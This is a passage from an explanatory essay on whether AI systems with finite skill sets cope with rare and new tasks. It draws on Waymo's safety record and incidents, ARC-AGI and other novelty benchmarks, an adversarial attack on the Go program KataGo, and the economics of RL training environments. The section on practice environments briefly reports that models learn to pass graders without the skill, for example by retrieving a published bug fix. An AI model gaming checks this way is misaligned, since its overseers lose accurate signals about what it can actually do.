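Arora and Goyal's premise that a model ten times larger makes about half as many avoidable errors leads to a similar figure. If the number of quanta grows in proportion to model size, then 10^α = 2, so α is about 0.3 and frequency falls as 1/rank^1.3, which is the middle row of the table. Each halving of the remaining failures would take ten times as many skills. This estimate is for predicting text, and an office's tasks could follow a different pattern.

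Later work mostly supports the model on artificial problems. Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues (2024) treated each skill in the odd-or-even problem as separate. After adjusting a single number to fit the data, they could predict when many different skills would appear. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), a study of factual questions, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. One large model got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% with around ten thousand. That fits the idea that frequency matters, though it doesn't show that the knowledge comes in indivisible pieces.

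Frequency isn't the only thing that determines the order in which networks learn skills. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark made artificial tasks in which some skills depended on others. Networks trained on a broad mixture learned the hard skills much sooner than networks trained only on the hard ones, because they could build on the easier skills. So even a network meant for one rare task may have to be trained on a broader range of tasks.

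### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the longest-running public trial of how well broad but limited skill handles rare events. Google began its project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, has offered the public driverless rides since 2020.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports on its safety page that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

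Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and other researchers can check the data. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covers the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

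The comparison's human figures exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. So the record is strong evidence about the trips Waymo accepts, which are a narrower set than the trips people make.

#### The curse of rarity

Even 271 million miles is not much for studying the rarest events. If something has not happened in n miles, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven nearly that far by June 2026. Its safety page groups deaths with serious injuries,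 which are common enough to compare.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named the problem in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Dangerous moments are so rare that nearly all driving data contains no information about them. This makes self-driving cars hard to train as well as to test, because a learning system gets few examples of the situations that matter most, and the mass of uneventful driving data obscures the little it can learn from them.

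Simulation can make rare events common. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry once in 10 million miles, and the car hits one in ten such pedestrians. Testers would have to drive about a billion real miles to see ten collisions. In a simulator that produces the event every 1,000 miles, they would need only 100,000 miles, and could divide the collision rate by 10,000 to get the real rate. In 2023 Feng, Liu and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea, in which simulated drivers learned when to behave dangerously, and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones.

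That works when somebody knows how often an event really happens and the simulator gets its details right. In February 2026 Waymo described a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can generate scenes its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It helps with the details because engineers no longer have to build each scene by hand. But somebody still has to ask for the right scene and look at enough of the surroundings to notice a problem.

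#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, as human drivers should, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. A simulation of one car at one such junction, run before the outage, would probably have found little wrong.

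The trouble came from the cars' requests for help. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to remote staff, and the car waits for a reply. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That arrangement works when the cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, three or four people are busy. If each car sends ten requests an hour, about 67 people are busy.

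Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Questions rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service an hour later. Its cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. In over 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dead traffic lights.

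Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, and it matters for any plan that relies on people to cover missing skills. Each car could handle most cases and sent a request for help when it was uncertain, but there had to be enough people to answer those requests on the worst day. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dead traffic lights, and a way to tell the cars that a district has lost power.

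#### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars had this skill but partly lost it after a software release in August 2025, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it had updated all 3,067 cars by mid-November.

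Waymo's engineers changed one part of a system and damaged another that depended on it, so a list of skills can shrink as well as grow. The affected task, which involved school buses, was not especially rare, since the buses stop on the same streets every weekday.

Asking for help didn't always prevent the failure either. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were getting on. Five human drivers also wrongly passed the bus.

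The regulator now doubts that the update was enough. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars considerably and had received no citations since March 2026.

#### Roadworks and floods

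Freeway roadworks are common, but the arrangement of cones, signs and lorries differs at each site. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. According to the report, this happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding another hazard.

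Waymo updated the software in June and went back to the freeways. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed stretch, and six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States and recalled 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

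A common type of task can therefore include many rare variants. An engineer who counted "roadworks" as one skill would have considered it mastered in June. If the engineer had counted each unusual layout as a separate type, many would have been new to the cars, and the engineer would have had to ask how well the cars' skill carried over to them.

Waymo at first dealt with floods differently. In April 2026 an empty car detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the interim remedy was to stop the cars from driving at times and places where floods on fast roads were more likely. This raises coverage by removing tasks from the distribution instead of adding a skill. It is a sensible way to run a taxi service, and an employer can do the same by keeping certain jobs away from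 an AI system, but someone else then has to drive those passengers or do those jobs.

### Frequency and cost

Coverage doesn't measure how much harm a system's failures do. For each type of task, the expected harm is the task's frequency multiplied by the chance that the system gets it wrong and by the harm each error does. Two systems with the same coverage can differ enormously in total expected harm.

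In the invented office, one request in 100 was to prepare a filing for a regulator. Suppose an assistant can do the other 99 and saves the firm £3 on each, or £297 in total. If it also attempts the filing, gets it wrong and costs the firm a £5,000 fine, the firm is about £4,700 worse off, even though the assistant can do 99% of the requests. If the assistant passed the filing to a person instead, the firm would keep most of the saving.

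Whether asking for help is worthwhile also depends on the cost of a mistake. If a person's check costs £20, it is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost is more than £20. For the filing, that means any chance above 0.4%. For an email that would cost £10 to put right, the check is never worthwhile. A system that asks for help only when it is very unsure will therefore ask too rarely when mistakes are expensive and too often when they are cheap.

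Waymo's cars have so far done less harm overall than human drivers. Human drivers injure many people through ordinary mistakes at intersections and when changing lanes, and Waymo's cars make far fewer of these mistakes. Most of the cars' failures in unusual situations have caused delay or alarm, but there are exceptions. One of the November 2026 recalls followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic, and federal investigators are examining a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Still, a passenger who wants to avoid injury has good reason to prefer a Waymo, even though it handles roadworks worse than a human driver does.

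Some of the disruption affects people outside the car and does not appear in a table of crashes. During the power cut, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent long periods on hold, once for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a city hearing, supervisors watched video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo's cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

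Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, and in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) he argues that regulators should demand some proof that the cars could cope with one, given how poorly they responded to a blackout. Suppose, for illustration, that once in every billion miles a disaster stops a whole fleet, blocks ambulances and leads to 300 extra serious injuries. That is 0.3 injuries per million miles, more than the 0.2 serious crashes per million miles that Waymo's cars currently avoid. A record of 271 million miles would have about a 76% chance of containing no such disaster.

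## How do such systems fare when the situation is new?

A task can be rare without being new. The invented office sends a filing to its regulator only occasionally, but whoever prepares it can look at the last one. The customs declaration was new when the firm began to export, because nobody there had ever seen one. AI systems cope better with some kinds of novelty than with others, so this section distinguishes four kinds.

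A situation can be new in several ways. It may be a *new combination of familiar parts*, as when an assistant that can translate Finnish and fill in expense forms gets an expense form in Finnish. Under *changed conditions*, the task stays the same but something around it changes, such as the layout of the expense form. There may be *an opponent who looks for weaknesses*, such as a fraudster who keeps varying a fake invoice until the assistant pays it. Or there may be *rules that the system has to discover*, as when a customs website rejects a declaration without giving a reason and the assistant has to work out by trial and error what the site will accept.

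The experiments with Skill-Mix and nested string functions tested new combinations of skills, which models often handled fairly well after training that rewarded combining them. Changed conditions, opponents and hidden rules have caused more trouble.

### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a high score on a task reveals little about how a machine will handle a new one, because developers can raise the score by building in knowledge of the task or adding enough training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, but a chess program may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet says that people who call the program intelligent are confusing the programmers' work with the program it produced.

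He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a single task, a much simplified version of his formula is

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The top line measures how far the final test goes beyond what the system practised. The bottom line measures how much the system contained about the task at the start and how much it took in later. Suppose two assistants end up equally good at customs declarations, and the difficulty is 0.6 for both. One needed 0.5 of prior knowledge and 0.7 of experience, so its efficiency is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The other needed 0.1 and 0.2, so its efficiency is 2. The two are equally skilled, but the second is four times as efficient. (The numbers are invented. The full definition averages over many tasks and uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly.)

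Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when a system only has to do a task as specified, which is a large concession to people who think narrow skills are enough. But he thinks the measure fails when a system must handle situations its creators did not plan for.

A situation can be new to a system without being new to its developers. A Waymo car that has never met an elephant on the road may still stop for one if its engineers put elephants in the simulator. If the situation is new to the developers too, they can't have prepared the car for it specifically, so the car has to rely on whatever more general ability it has. Chollet wants tests that present situations new to both. Such tests are hard to maintain, because once developers know what a test looks like, they can prepare for it.

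### Familiar problems, altered

Researchers test how models handle new situations by taking problems that may have been in the training data and altering them without changing the reasoning they require. A lower score on the altered version suggests that a model was relying partly on memory. But the altered version may just be harder, so a fair experiment also tests people on both versions.

For *LINGOLY-TOO*, Jude Khouja and colleagues (2025) altered problems from linguistics olympiads. In these problems, contestants see a few sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and work out its grammar. A model may already know something about the language, so the researchers consistently swapped letters. In Finnish, for example, *kala* means "fish" and *kalat* is its plural. If k becomes m, a becomes o, l becomes r and t becomes p, the words turn into *moro* and *morop*. A solver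 can still see that an added letter marks the plural, but knowing Finnish no longer helps.

The best models' score fell from about 0.59 to 0.48 on the respelled problems. When 172 people were randomly given original or respelled problems, they scored about six percentage points lower on the respelled ones. The strange spelling gave people some trouble too, so the models' whole 11-point drop shouldn't be attributed to being unable to rely on memory. The human trial used only a small selection of the problems, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable.

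Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) tested people and GPT models on analogies between strings of letters, some using a reordered alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins m, q, d, t, b. If "m q d" changes to "m q t", then "q d t" should change to "q d b", because the last letter moves one place forward in this alphabet. On simple problems like this, people's scores stayed high when the alphabet changed, but the models' scores fell sharply. On more complex problems, people and models both did badly with either alphabet.

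Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied in 2025 that the models' difficulty was with counting places in an unfamiliar alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to do the counting, it did about as well as people. This suggests that a model can fail an altered problem because it lacks one small skill, even if it understands the pattern. Someone can then supply a tool for the missing skill, but they first have to find out which skill it is, and a user who sees only wrong answers may not be able to tell.

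Small changes can also matter in more practical subjects, such as medicine. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by about 38 for Llama 3.3. The study had no comparison group of doctors, who might also have found the new wording harder. The difference between the models is more informative than either drop alone, since both faced the same change.

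### An opponent who looks for weaknesses

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo did not change during this training, and the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the attacker still won 72%.

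Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by letting KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding that ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs.

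KataGo had learned from tens of millions of games against itself, but its copies apparently almost never tried this strategy, so the practice had not prepared it. An opponent can also make a rare failure common. Suppose one ordinary game in 10,000 contains a dangerous ring, and KataGo wins all the others. Its coverage of ordinary games is 99.99%. Against an opponent who can create a ring in every game, KataGo may win only 3% with the same skills. The earlier estimates of coverage assumed that the mix of tasks did not change in response to the system, but a fraudster who finds a weakness will keep using it.

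Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For each, they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Adding hand-made ring positions to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Alternating rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design | 78% |

The first two defences protected against attacks the programs had been trained on. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to recognise particular cases without learning the general danger. That is discouraging because Go programs are already superhuman and play on a small board with fixed rules, while an office assistant has to deal with far more kinds of trick.

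A person who lost to the ring once would probably watch for it in the next game, but KataGo's network doesn't change between games. However, nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion, so champions might have equally odd weaknesses that nobody has found. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well people would resist the same kind of search. It is still good evidence about deployed AI systems, because attackers can often test those repeatedly and can sometimes download a copy.

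### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test whether a system can discover rules. Each task contains a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid is 3×3 and the second is 9×9. With an invented pattern, a pair looks like this, where X is a coloured cell:

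```
X . X        X . X . . . X . X
. X .        . X . . . . . X .
. . .        . . . . . . . . .
             . . . X . X . . .
             . . . . X . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
```

The large grid has room for nine copies of the small one, and a copy appears wherever the small grid has a coloured cell. Each task has a different rule and requires only basic notions, such as objects and simple geometry. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to complete an ARC-AGI-1 task. The foundation had earlier reported that two people scored 97% and 98%, though they were probably better than most. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested over 1,700 people, who averaged about 64% on the harder public tasks.

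Machines did badly on these tasks for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says OpenAI's general models rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public tasks, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks, an ability that earlier GPT models had never shown.

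ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People need about five minutes per task. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained participants, and at least two people solved each one. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By November 2026, the highest score ARC Prize listed was 95.8%.

The foundation thinks some of this progress came from developers training their models, deliberately or not, on an enormous number of similar puzzles, rather than from flexibility. A developer could have a model invent and solve grid puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times. The private test tasks would still be new, but they would closely resemble some of the practice ones. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number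 code for colours, such as 3 for green, in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from practice.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with short video games without instructions. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers tried to make every game different from existing games and from one another.

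The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. For each level solved, the score is that person's number of actions divided by the model's, squared and capped at 1. If the person needed 50 actions, a model that needed 200 scores 6.25% and one that needed 100 scores 25%, so halving the number of actions quadruples the score. A model's score can therefore rise faster than the number of games it can solve.

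People also score lower than one might expect. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that each game had players who solved it. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate seems plausible because, under the test's formula, a person who took 1.4 times as many actions as the standard would score only 51%.

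At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, by the foundation's revised figures. Developers can raise a score by building their own knowledge of a task into the system. In one early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software that people had designed by hand for that game. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game, so nearly all the useful knowledge about the first game had come from the designers. Official tests do not allow such software.

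Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

### Why one model got two scores

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories to fit in the context window.

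OpenAI had identified the problem in July. The harness ARC Prize was then using discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

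Neither setting contains any advice about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such settings fair if every customer can use them and the developers did not make them for the test. He would exclude software that includes knowledge of the test's format. That distinction seems reasonable. A firm would use the model with its working memory switched on, so 99.9% is probably the more useful figure in practice.

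For comparisons over time, 62.7% is the safer figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness.

Several models have done about as well since then. ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026 include these:

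| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which matches its result with the adapter, so the newest scores should probably not be compared with 62.7%. Inkling 2 Small, in the bottom half of the table, is within two points of the leaders on ARC-AGI-1 but gets almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore be very good at finding the rule behind a few grids and nearly helpless at finding the rules of a game, even though the two skills sound similar.

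### Flexible learning or preparation?

The strong scores are hard to explain by memory alone. The test games are not public, yet Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

The format had been public since March, so these games were new to the models but not entirely new to their developers. ARC Prize calls Astra real progress but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and don't represent the open-ended real world. Before any model did well, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, had already said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score wouldn't mean AGI, though low scores showed that AGI hadn't arrived.

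Preparation should help less with games of a different kind. Guanghan Ning runs one such test, Witness, in which the player draws a path through a grid and has to discover which paths the game allows. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

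Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from one genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a weak result on one game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on more than one type of Witness puzzle, though still far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Neither knew what data Anthropic had used for training.

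A larger study followed in September. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, solving 24% of the levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved 23%. Astra's score is far below its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, partly because a run ended at the first level the model failed to solve, and all the later levels counted as failures. A model that solved five levels and got stuck on the sixth scored 25%, even if it could have solved some of the other fourteen. Astra finished all 20 levels in 10 of its 85 runs, compared with two each for Fable 5 and Opus 5.

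Witness also limits models to their own notes about the rules and a record of recent attempts. This is closer to ARC's Standard harness than to the adapter, so 62.7% is the fairer comparison. On a similar measure of efficiency, Astra scored 27.6 out of 100 on the first five levels of each Witness game. The gap is still large, which is consistent with models having practised ARC's kind of game more. But the Witness games may be harder, and the study doesn't report how often ordinary people solve them.

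On these results, the best models can discover rules that nobody has told them, but they are much better at it in a kind of puzzle that their developers had months to prepare for. It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond puzzles. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding work. Users also complained that it paused long tasks to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops. These complaints are weak evidence because TecStudio got them from another website, but the coding score suggests that a perfect score on new games doesn't guarantee better performance at familiar work.

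### When someone supplies the rules

Ning and colleagues also tested whether models struggle more with finding a game's rules or with following them. On eight public games, they gave models the true rules at the start. Opus 5's score on the first five levels rose from 59.9 to 97.8, and it solved all five in every one of its 40 runs. It could follow rules it had never practised almost perfectly, so most of its earlier difficulty was in finding them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it had difficulty even with the rules.

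In the invented office, a model like Opus 5 would therefore have a good chance of handling the customs declaration if the guidance explained what to put in each box. It would have more trouble with a website that rejected the form without giving a reason. Many unfamiliar office tasks come with a manual or a colleague who can explain them. This helps a system that, like assistant Y, can follow new instructions, even if it is poor at working out rules for itself.

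The Witness games normally describe the board in text with a legend. When the models received the raw grid instead, several did much worse, while Opus 5's score hardly changed.

Training a model to discover rules helps it somewhat with rules it has not met. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 games, then tested it on others. The model improved on new combinations of the rules it had practised and on new kinds of rules. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100, and it gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of similar reasoning. These gains are small, and the same training did not improve a model about a third of the size.

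## Can missing skills be added as fast as they are needed?

A system that can't do a task today may be able to do it next month, because developers keep training their models in new skills. Assistant X, which only follows stored procedures, would have been at little disadvantage if its supplier had sent it a customs procedure the week the firm began to export. A finite list of skills could therefore be enough in practice if it grew as fast as new skills were needed.

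How fast the set of skills has to grow depends on how quickly the work changes. Suppose new kinds of task take over 10% of an office's work each year, at a steady rate, and each then stays for years. If developers take six months to add each missing skill, the system can't do about 5% of the work at any moment (10% a year × half a year). If they take two weeks, that share falls to about 0.4%. For a person who needs a week to learn each new task, it is about 0.2%. These figures assume that developers add every missing skill and that the tasks last. A task that lasts only a month ends before a six-month project can help.

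### Practice environments

Developers add many skills by reinforcement learning in practice environments, which are pieces of software where a model can attempt a task again and again. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that build these environments. One of their examples is a copy of Airbnb's website with realistic listings. Training on it has three parts:

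1. The task tells the model to find, say, the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The model receives a description of each page and responds with clicks and typing.
2. An automatic check, or grader, compares the model's final answer with the right one and gives the attempt a score.
3. The update changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts.

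If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including a success. Skills that a model lacks completely are the hardest to add this way. Developers can start with easier tasks until the model sometimes succeeds at the hard one, or they can first train it to imitate recorded solutions.

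A model can also learn to pass the check without learning the skill. If it has to fix a bug, it may search for the published solution or find it in a later version of the code that the builders left in the environment. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of work. Some skills are also hard to check automatically. One is writing maintainable code, because programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how easy they are to maintain.

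### What a skill costs

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* estimates that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse to train later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Writing a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that training on each task uses about $2,400 of computing.

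Estimates of total spending differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three to five times into 2026. If that spending were $50 million, fivefold growth would bring it to $250 million, only a quarter of $1 billion. Investors still expect the market to grow. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old start-up that builds environments, had reached a valuation of $750 million.

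As a rough estimate, suppose a typical skill takes 100 tasks, each costing $1,000 to write and $2,400 to train on, or $340,000 per skill. Extending a list from 10,000 skills to 100,000 to cover more of the long tail would then cost about $31 billion. If the need for skills falls as 1/rank, that would raise coverage from 68% to 84%. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The cost would therefore be enormous but not unthinkable for the industry, which would have to pay part of it again whenever the tasks changed.

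The supply of good tasks may be a tighter limit than money. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts who can write tasks aren't especially hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said that only the difficulty of producing enough good tasks kept the company from earning more.

### Does the practice carry over?

The calculation treats every skill as separate, so it is too pessimistic if practising one skill improves others. People in the industry seem to think whether this happens depends on the skill. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and a researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills.

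In some experiments, training a model on one skill has improved others. In *SWE-RL* (2025), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model only to fix software problems. The model also improved on five other kinds of test, including mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained to imitate solutions got worse on those tests on average. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. In their own experiment, gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics alone carried over to other subjects, while training by imitation often damaged existing abilities.

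So the method of training matters as well as the subject. But these tests were mostly examinations in familiar subjects, whereas an office's first customs declaration is an unfamiliar task. The training on Witness puzzles was closer to that case because the model had to handle new kinds of rules, and the gains were only a few points.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel sees the market for practice environments as evidence against AGI arriving soon. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in training them beforehand to build financial models in Excel. If they won't, AGI isn't close. He notes that people don't need to rehearse with every program they might use.

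Patel's main example is a conversation over dinner. A biologist said that she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are useful. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and next week she will have another small task specific to that laboratory. Nobody would build a training programme for each of these tasks, and a person can do them without one. He concludes that a predefined set of skills can't automate even a single job.

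Patel draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge points out that Qwen3, from 2025, has nearly the same design as Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He attributes the improvement to training data that closely matches the tasks models are tested on. He compares Qwen3 to a child prepared for one exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. He admits he has no detailed evidence, but suggests that researchers train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with equal computing power, to see whether the design or the data made more difference.

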